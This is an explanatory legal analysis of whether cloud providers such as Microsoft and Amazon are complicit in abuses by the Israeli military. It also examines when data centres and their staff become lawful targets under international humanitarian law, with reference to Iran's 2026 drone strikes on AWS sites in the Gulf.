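Arguments about the companies' responsibility mostly rely on the standards below. The customary-law test comes from *Furundžija*, a 1998 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not binding law, but Microsoft says its human rights programme follows them.

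| Standard | Who can be responsible | Connection to the wrong | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary international law on aiding and abetting | Individuals; lawyers dispute whether companies can be too | Practical assistance, encouragement or moral support with a substantial effect on the crime | Knowledge that the help assists the crime |
| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c) | Individuals only | Aiding, abetting or otherwise assisting, including by providing the means | Acting "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime" |
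| UN Guiding Principles | Companies | Causing harm, contributing to it, or being directly linked to it through a business relationship | No fixed requirement, though what a company knows affects what it should do |

Suppose a provider sells ordinary cloud storage to an army. Credible reports then show that one unit stores a whole population's phone calls on the provider's servers and consults them when planning airstrikes, some of which are unlawful. The provider reads the reports and continues to sell the army storage.

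Under the customary test, the company has given practical assistance and probably has the necessary knowledge, at least from the day it read the reports. An accomplice need not want the crime to happen. Under *Furundžija*, he need not know exactly which crime will follow, as long as he is aware that one of several probably will. Sales made before the reports are harder to condemn, unless someone at the company already knew.

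It is much less certain whether the storage had a "substantial effect" on the crimes. A prosecutor would have to show that the stored calls made a real difference, though not that they were indispensable. That could be difficult because an army has many other sources of intelligence. Recording everyone's calls may violate the right to privacy without being an international crime in itself, although a prosecutor could argue that it forms part of one, such as persecution. A criminal case might therefore fail for lack of evidence about the strikes, even if reporters proved the surveillance beyond doubt.

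The Rome Statute's purpose requirement is harder to satisfy. In 2016, ICC judges held in a case about corrupted witnesses that a helper must intend to facilitate the offence, not just know that the help will assist it. A provider that keeps selling storage for the revenue does not obviously have that intention. Custom work on the surveillance system would be better evidence of it than storage sales. Prosecutors might prefer Article 25(3)(d), which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose and can apply when the contributor knows the group intends to commit the crime. The ICC tries only individuals, so the defendant would be an executive or an engineer.

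Under the Guiding Principles, the provider does not cause the abuse, because the army decides what to record and whom to bomb. But the provider is at least directly linked to the abuse, since the army uses its service to carry it out. A linked company should use whatever influence it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. A company that contributes to the abuse must stop doing so and help remedy the harm. In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office said that a company can move from being linked to an abuse to contributing to it if it learns of the abuse and over time takes no reasonable steps to address it. A provider that reads the reports of abuse and changes nothing fits that description.

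In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft promises to look for harms it may "cause, contribute to, or be directly linked with", but it has not said which of these terms, if any, describes its work for Unit 8200. In Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), rights groups called on the company to suspend activities "contributing to grave human rights abuses". The difference between contributing to harm and being directly linked with it matters to Palestinians because only a company that caused or contributed to harm would owe them a remedy.

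### The rights groups' case

On 2 December 2025 seven organisations warned Microsoft and its executives that they could face civil and criminal liability. Their letter, the Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025), argues that the company meets both parts of the customary test.

The groups' evidence of knowledge includes orders of the International Court of Justice, the ICC's arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, UN reports, Microsoft's own dealings with the military, and the employees' protests. Even protests that failed to change a contract could therefore help to show that executives had fair warning.

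As evidence of substantial effect, they point to the army's shortage of computing capacity when it invaded Gaza. They also cite reports that Microsoft engineers built Unit 8200 a segregated area within Azure with its own security features, and that engineers from the company and the unit were in contact daily. A similar letter to Google, the Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations*, followed in May 2026.

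Some of the groups' claims go beyond the evidence. They say the International Court of Justice found it "plausible" that Israel was committing genocide, but the court's president at the time later explained that it had found only that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, which the court could safeguard while the case continued. The ICC warrants mainly concern starvation and the obstruction of aid, and recorded phone calls would contribute little to either. The groups also write that the scale and speed of the campaign would have been "impossible" without Microsoft. Col. Dembinsky's remarks support only the weaker claim that commercial services were very useful. The argument that the providers knew is stronger, because a UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israeli forces had committed genocide, which gave executives a warning even if they disagree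 with the conclusion.

In May 2026 Amnesty International, EFF and three other groups sent a separate letter, Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. The letter alleges that Microsoft helped transfer Unit 8200's data from Europe to Israel before the cut-off. The data reportedly moved within days of the Guardian's article, so any such help would have come after the company knew of the reports. Microsoft's summary mentions only public reporting that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor.

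The coalition behind the December 2025 letter wrote again on 7 December 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the coalition wants Microsoft to publish its full findings on Unit 8200 and commission an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts. It also demands that Microsoft end any service that may contribute to violations. Microsoft had not replied when the Business & Human Rights Centre asked it to respond to the first letter.

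### How strong are the defences?

Microsoft describes its dealings with the ministry as a "standard commercial relationship". International judges have disagreed about when general-purpose help makes a supplier complicit in crimes. In 2013 appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces, because he had not specifically directed his aid at their crimes. Less than a year later, other appeal judges at the same tribunal rejected that requirement. A company selling ordinary storage would have a strong defence if a court followed the Perišić ruling, but under the later one the case would depend largely on what the company knew and how much its help contributed to the crimes.

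The groups rely on a precedent from 1946, when a British military court convicted businessmen who had supplied Zyklon B to Nazi camps. The gas was a commercial pesticide, but that did not excuse men who knew the SS was killing people with it. The comparison has limits, because the gas killed the victims directly, whereas several human decisions separate a stored phone call from an airstrike. Still, the case shows that someone can be guilty for selling an ordinary product. Microsoft's defence is also weaker where its engineers adapted the service for one intelligence unit.

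Customer privacy can explain why a provider did not know what an army stored, but not why it kept selling after credible reports appeared, since a company can close an account without reading any files.

A provider could also argue that it was helping a state defend itself after the Hamas attack. Supplying an army for lawful operations is not a crime, and much of what the Israeli military does with rented servers may be lawful. But a state's right to defend itself does not excuse war crimes, so the argument covers only help with lawful operations.

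The providers' best defence on present evidence is that nobody has linked their services to a particular unlawful strike. A prosecutor would have to identify a crime and show how a service helped to commit it, whereas the groups argue from the scale of the campaign. Their approach suits genocide or persecution, where a court examines a pattern of conduct, better than it suits a single war crime, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the pattern was criminal.

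This defence is much weaker under the Guiding Principles, which expect companies to act on risks before anyone has proved harm. On the public evidence, Microsoft was at least directly linked to abusive surveillance, and its custom engineering makes it reasonable to accuse it of contributing to that surveillance. Criminal complicity in killings remains unproven. Amazon could be in a worse position than Microsoft if it now holds the Unit 8200 archive, because it would have taken the data after the reports appeared. It also could not easily plead a lack of influence over a customer it reportedly promised never to suspend.

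### Courts, regulators and shareholders

No court is known to have found Microsoft, Google or Amazon liable for the Israeli military's use of their services. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* on 23 June 2026 made such a ruling much less likely in the United States.

Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement, had sued the networking company Cisco and two of its executives. They said that Cisco had knowingly built and maintained a surveillance system that enabled Chinese authorities to identify, detain and torture them. An appeals court allowed the case to proceed in 2023, and the rights groups cited that ruling in their letter to Microsoft. The Supreme Court reversed it. Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues, in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, explain how the decision affects the two laws on which such cases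 mostly relied:

- The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal courts over violations of international law. By six votes to three, the justices held that courts may not create new grounds for such suits, including aiding and abetting. They left that to Congress, partly because judging a foreign government's conduct can harm foreign policy.
- The Torture Victim Protection Act allows suits against people who "subject" others to torture or extrajudicial killing. The Court held that it does not cover those who merely help. Only two justices dissented on this point.

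The Court did not decide whether Cisco had helped anyone commit torture, nor did it change the international definition of aiding and abetting. But Palestinians can no longer use either law to sue a provider for aiding abuses. As Livshiz and colleagues note, plaintiffs can still try state or foreign law. The groups' letter lists several possible claims under state law, including wrongful death and battery. Those would generally require an identified victim and an injury that a court could trace to the company, so the lack of a link to particular strikes would be a serious problem there too. American laws against genocide and war crimes also remain in force, but only prosecutors can bring charges under them.

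European data protection law avoids that difficulty, because a regulator can punish the unlawful handling of personal data without deciding whether it led to a death. The groups argue that Microsoft broke the law by holding Palestinians' calls in Dutch and Irish data centres without their consent or any legitimate purpose. They put the maximum fine at $11.27 billion, or 4 per cent of annual turnover. Microsoft could reply that it only processed the data on the ministry's behalf, and the maximum fine for breaching a processor's own duties is half that amount. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025, and no decision appears to have followed.

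Some shareholders have pressed Microsoft too. Their proposal on human rights checks failed in December 2025 but won just over 26 per cent of the vote, a substantial share for a measure that management opposed. A Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders have filed it again for the annual meeting on 8 December 2026. They hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as the previous year's sponsors but a tiny fraction of a company worth trillions. They complain that the June summary leaves out whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza.

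## Do data centres and their staff become lawful targets?

Supplying an army can also expose a provider's buildings and staff to attack. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to the AWS statement that Chan reported in *Iran's revenge* (2026). No country is known to have deliberately bombed commercial data centres before.

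International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, protects civilian buildings and people from deliberate attack. A data centre can lose that protection if a military uses it in the fighting. Most of its staff remain protected even when the building has become a lawful target.

### What Iran hit, and why

The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used on the fires did further damage. The disrupted services included the taxi and delivery app Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down, though the bank did not name AWS as the cause. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE "availability zones" (separate clusters of data centres). Haranas reported in *AWS ‘Unable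 To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline.

Iran's Fars News Agency wrote that Iran deliberately targeted Amazon's data centre in Bahrain "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on that claim (Kahn, 2026). On 11 March Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, listed about 30 sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other American companies as "enemy technology infrastructure" (Desmarais, 2026).

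On 31 March the Guards named 18 American companies and accused the industry of designing and tracking assassination targets, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). They told employees to evacuate and residents within a kilometre to seek safety. Quartz reported that Intel said it was taking steps to protect its workers in the region. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iranian state media claimed a strike on an Oracle site in Dubai on 2 April.

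Iran's own data centres came under attack too. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck one in Tehran run by the state-owned Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*.

The US military uses commercial clouds from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon contract for "mission-critical" cloud services. Several news organisations reported that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the Iran campaign. Claude stayed in use despite the government's dispute with Anthropic because the Pentagon had allowed up to six months to replace it.

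There is no public evidence that the data centres Iran damaged were used for any military work. US rules require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. The main legal analysis of the strikes, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, found no public sign of such an exception for the Gulf. It does say that a military might want servers there because data takes time to travel, and AI that supports fast-moving operations works better close to them. Any military use of the Gulf sites is therefore more likely to have been for running AI than for storage.

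The data centres may simply have been easy to hit. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and some of those that got through struck airports and hotels. Data centres are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own.

### When a data centre is a military objective

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines them by two conditions, and an object must meet both:

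1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage.

Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law. It applies equally to the side that started the war and the side defending itself.

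For data centres, the important words are "use", meaning what the military does with the building now, and "purpose", meaning what it intends to do with it later. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon satisfies neither, because the law classifies particular objects rather than companies. Amazon, like most of the companies on Iran's lists, owns warehouses and offices unconnected to any war. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that legality depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment".

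Past use alone does not make a data centre a lawful target. Amazon's data centre in Indiana would not be a target today just because it was used to help build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said it could become one if the military's version of the model were being trained there now, for example to classify objects better.

Three imaginary data centres show how the conditions work.

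A data centre that stores only personnel records for civilian government employees, such as the park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers, remains a civilian object. Even if its customer is part of an army, the records contribute nothing to military action.

The second data centre runs AI that searches drone video for targets. This is plainly an effective contribution to military action, and destroying the servers would slow the enemy's attacks, so the building is a military objective.

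The third data centre runs the same AI and also holds a hospital's patient records. It too is a military objective, because holding those records does not cancel the military use. Lawyers call such a building a dual-use object. The attacker must still consider the patients, under rules that apply once the building qualifies as a military objective.

By this test, some of the Israeli military's rented servers look more like lawful targets than the Gulf sites do. The military reportedly consulted intelligence stored on AWS before airstrikes on Gaza. The data centre that held it would probably meet the first condition, although nobody has publicly identified the building. Microsoft kept Unit 8200's archive of phone calls in the Netherlands, a country outside the war, so the UN Charter's limits on the use of force would forbid most attacks there even if the building counted as a military objective.

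### What an attacker must know first

The prevailing view is that an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military objective must treat it as civilian. The Pentagon's law of war manual requires commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. The attacker does not need complete certainty. Just Security describes a sliding scale on which the acceptable amount of doubt depends partly on the value of the target and on how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong.

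An attacker has to find out what a building does before striking it, and cannot use the strike to find out. Iran's stated reason fails this rule if Fars reported it accurately. Iran could have had secret intelligence about the sites, and what its commanders knew at the time matters more than what has since become public, but it has published no such intelligence. If the sites did no military work and were not about to, the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects.

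Reliable information is hard to get. Castellanos-Jankiewicz pointed out that providers themselves have a limited view of what runs in their data centres, which also hinders an enemy trying to obey the law.

### Soldiers and patients in one building

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

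Governments and lawyers disagree about what counts as harm inside a dual-use building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as the military objective, at least when an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to the civilian parts as well. For the data centre that serves both an army and a hospital, the assessments would look like this:

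| Expected harm | United States and Israel | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed or injured in or near the building | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to neighbouring civilian buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to servers used only by the hospital | Does not count | Counts, if the attacker could identify them |
| Patients who die because the hospital loses its records | Counts, if foreseeable | Counts, if foreseeable |
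| Customers who cannot use a banking app | Does not count | Does not count |

The views differ only about the hospital's servers. A few racks of equipment would rarely outweigh the advantage of stopping an enemy's targeting system, so the choice of view alone may not decide many cases. It matters more for precautions. On the Red Cross view, an attacker who could disable the military servers with a cyber operation, or hit only the hall that contains them, would have to do so to spare the rest. The choice would also matter more if data counted as an object, which lawyers dispute, because the permanent loss of patient records would then be a harm in its own right.

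The last row covers most of the disruption reported after the March strikes. Being unable to pay or order a taxi is an inconvenience, which does not count in the assessment unless it leads to physical consequences, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a system's function can ever count without such consequences.

### How much backups matter

Cloud providers routinely keep copies of data in several places, so destroying one building may achieve little. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D’Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a Red Cross and Geneva Academy report, suggests that an attacker may struggle to show any definite advantage when traffic can switch elsewhere at once, in which case the building would remain civilian. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR,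 takes nearly the opposite position, that the assessment of advantage must ignore backups. Just Security takes a middle position, that hitting one of several copies still offers a definite advantage, but a smaller one, so less civilian harm is enough to make the attack excessive.

The middle course, which treats a backup as relevant but not decisive, fits the law best. The definition of a military objective refers to the circumstances at the time, which include a working backup, so an attacker should probably take it into account. But if backups always kept a building civilian, an army could protect its whole network by copying everything, and no single data centre would ever be a lawful target.

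A backup preserves stored files, but it does not replace the processors that run an AI system, and other sites may have none to spare. An attacker can also hit several sites at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian 2026) reports that this happened in March, and that the damage defeated the usual arrangements for switching between sites. Backups reduce the civilian harm from an attack as well as its military advantage. Most AWS customers in the Gulf resumed operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy, and a hospital that can do the same within minutes would suffer much less from an attack.

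### When staff lose their protection

Employees of a cloud provider are civilians. An enemy may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do so. In 2009 the Red Cross published guidance on what direct participation means. It is not binding, but lawyers widely use it as a starting point. An act must meet all three of its conditions:

1. **Harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
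2. **Direct causation.** The act causes the harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated military operation that does.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The person's act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

A maintenance technician who replaces failed drives and repairs the cooling does not meet the second condition, even if the servers run a targeting system. The guidance excludes work that merely builds up or maintains a side's ability to fight, including most weapons-factory work. The technician may not know whose data is on the drives, in which case the third condition is not met either. An attack on the data centre could still lawfully kill the technician if the building were a military objective and the expected civilian deaths were not excessive.

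A general support engineer, who sets up accounts and fixes faults for many customers including an army, is also protected. The Microsoft engineers who reportedly helped to build Unit 8200's segregated area in Azure were probably protected too, since they were adding to the unit's capacity rather than taking part in a particular operation. An engineer could still be complicit in a crime without becoming a lawful target, because complicity is a separate legal question. Cybersecurity support is riskier. Greipl and colleagues conclude that sharing threat information to protect civilian systems is not direct participation in hostilities, but that sharing it to defend a military objective might be.

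An engineer who tunes a live targeting tool comes much closer to participating directly in hostilities. The guidance gives identifying targets and passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as examples of direct participation. If the engineer adjusts the software during an operation so that it finds missile launchers that aircraft are about to bomb, that work probably meets all three conditions.

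The engineer's status is less clear if they improve the tool throughout a campaign without knowing which strikes will follow. Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, helps the US military identify targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) argues that an engineer involved in operating Maven against Iran may be participating directly in hostilities, because the campaign is itself a planned operation. That reading is plausible for someone who works alongside the analysts every day. But it stretches the requirement that the work be tied to a specific operation, and a broad enough definition of "campaign" could cover anyone who improves a weapon in wartime. The article treats most Palantir employees as protected, including those who work on the company's general AI infrastructure.

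Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the Just Security analysis, has proposed a different test, based on how critical a person's work is to the violence. He applied it to Iranian nuclear scientists, and most lawyers disagree with him. They object that almost any talented specialist at an important supplier could then become a target, and that the attacker would decide who was critical.

On the Red Cross view, the engineer who tuned the tool regains protection when that work stops, so an enemy could not lawfully bomb the engineer's home that evening. Critics call this a "revolving door" and argue that people who participate repeatedly should remain targets until they stop permanently. On either view, the Guards' threat against 18 companies was much too broad. It did not distinguish engineers working on a targeting system from human resources staff, and in cases of doubt an attacker must presume that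 an employee is protected.

### Keeping military and civilian work apart

A defending state must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, and mixing military and civilian work in one data centre puts civilians at risk. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks such mixing could itself raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or more harmful. An attacker would still have to follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

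A state can avoid commercial data centres. South Korea built a separate one for its defence documents, and a North Korean attack on it did not affect civilian services. A state can also rent separate buildings. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served by data centres in Iowa and Virginia, and Amazon sells it self-contained modular data centres that it can deploy in remote locations. An army that has to share a data centre can at least keep its systems away from servers that hold health or banking data. Separation makes military data centres easier to recognise, which armies may dislike, but it also protects civilian ones.

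The law is unsettled on how far military and civilian cloud customers must be kept separate. Greipl and colleagues recommend that companies separate them where feasible, but leave open whether a state's duty to take precautions requires this. Separation costs money and is not always technically possible, and some of it has to be in place before a war begins. Israel could argue that its wartime shortage of servers made full separation infeasible.

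SMEX argues that data centres should never be lawful targets, because hospitals, schools and government offices depend on them. Its director compares them to the electric grid and sewage systems. The lawyers who apply the ordinary test for military objectives recognise no such exemption. The comparison with the grid also weakens SMEX's argument, because a power station that supplies a military base can itself be a military objective. A complete ban on attacking data centres would need a new agreement between states, and it would give armies a reason to move their targeting systems into the protected buildings.

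SMEX partly concedes that data centres can become lawful targets, since it urges governments and companies to take precautions to prevent this. It calls for a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses. Under the existing test, this separation would give civilian data centres most of the protection SMEX wants, if attackers could tell which ones were civilian.
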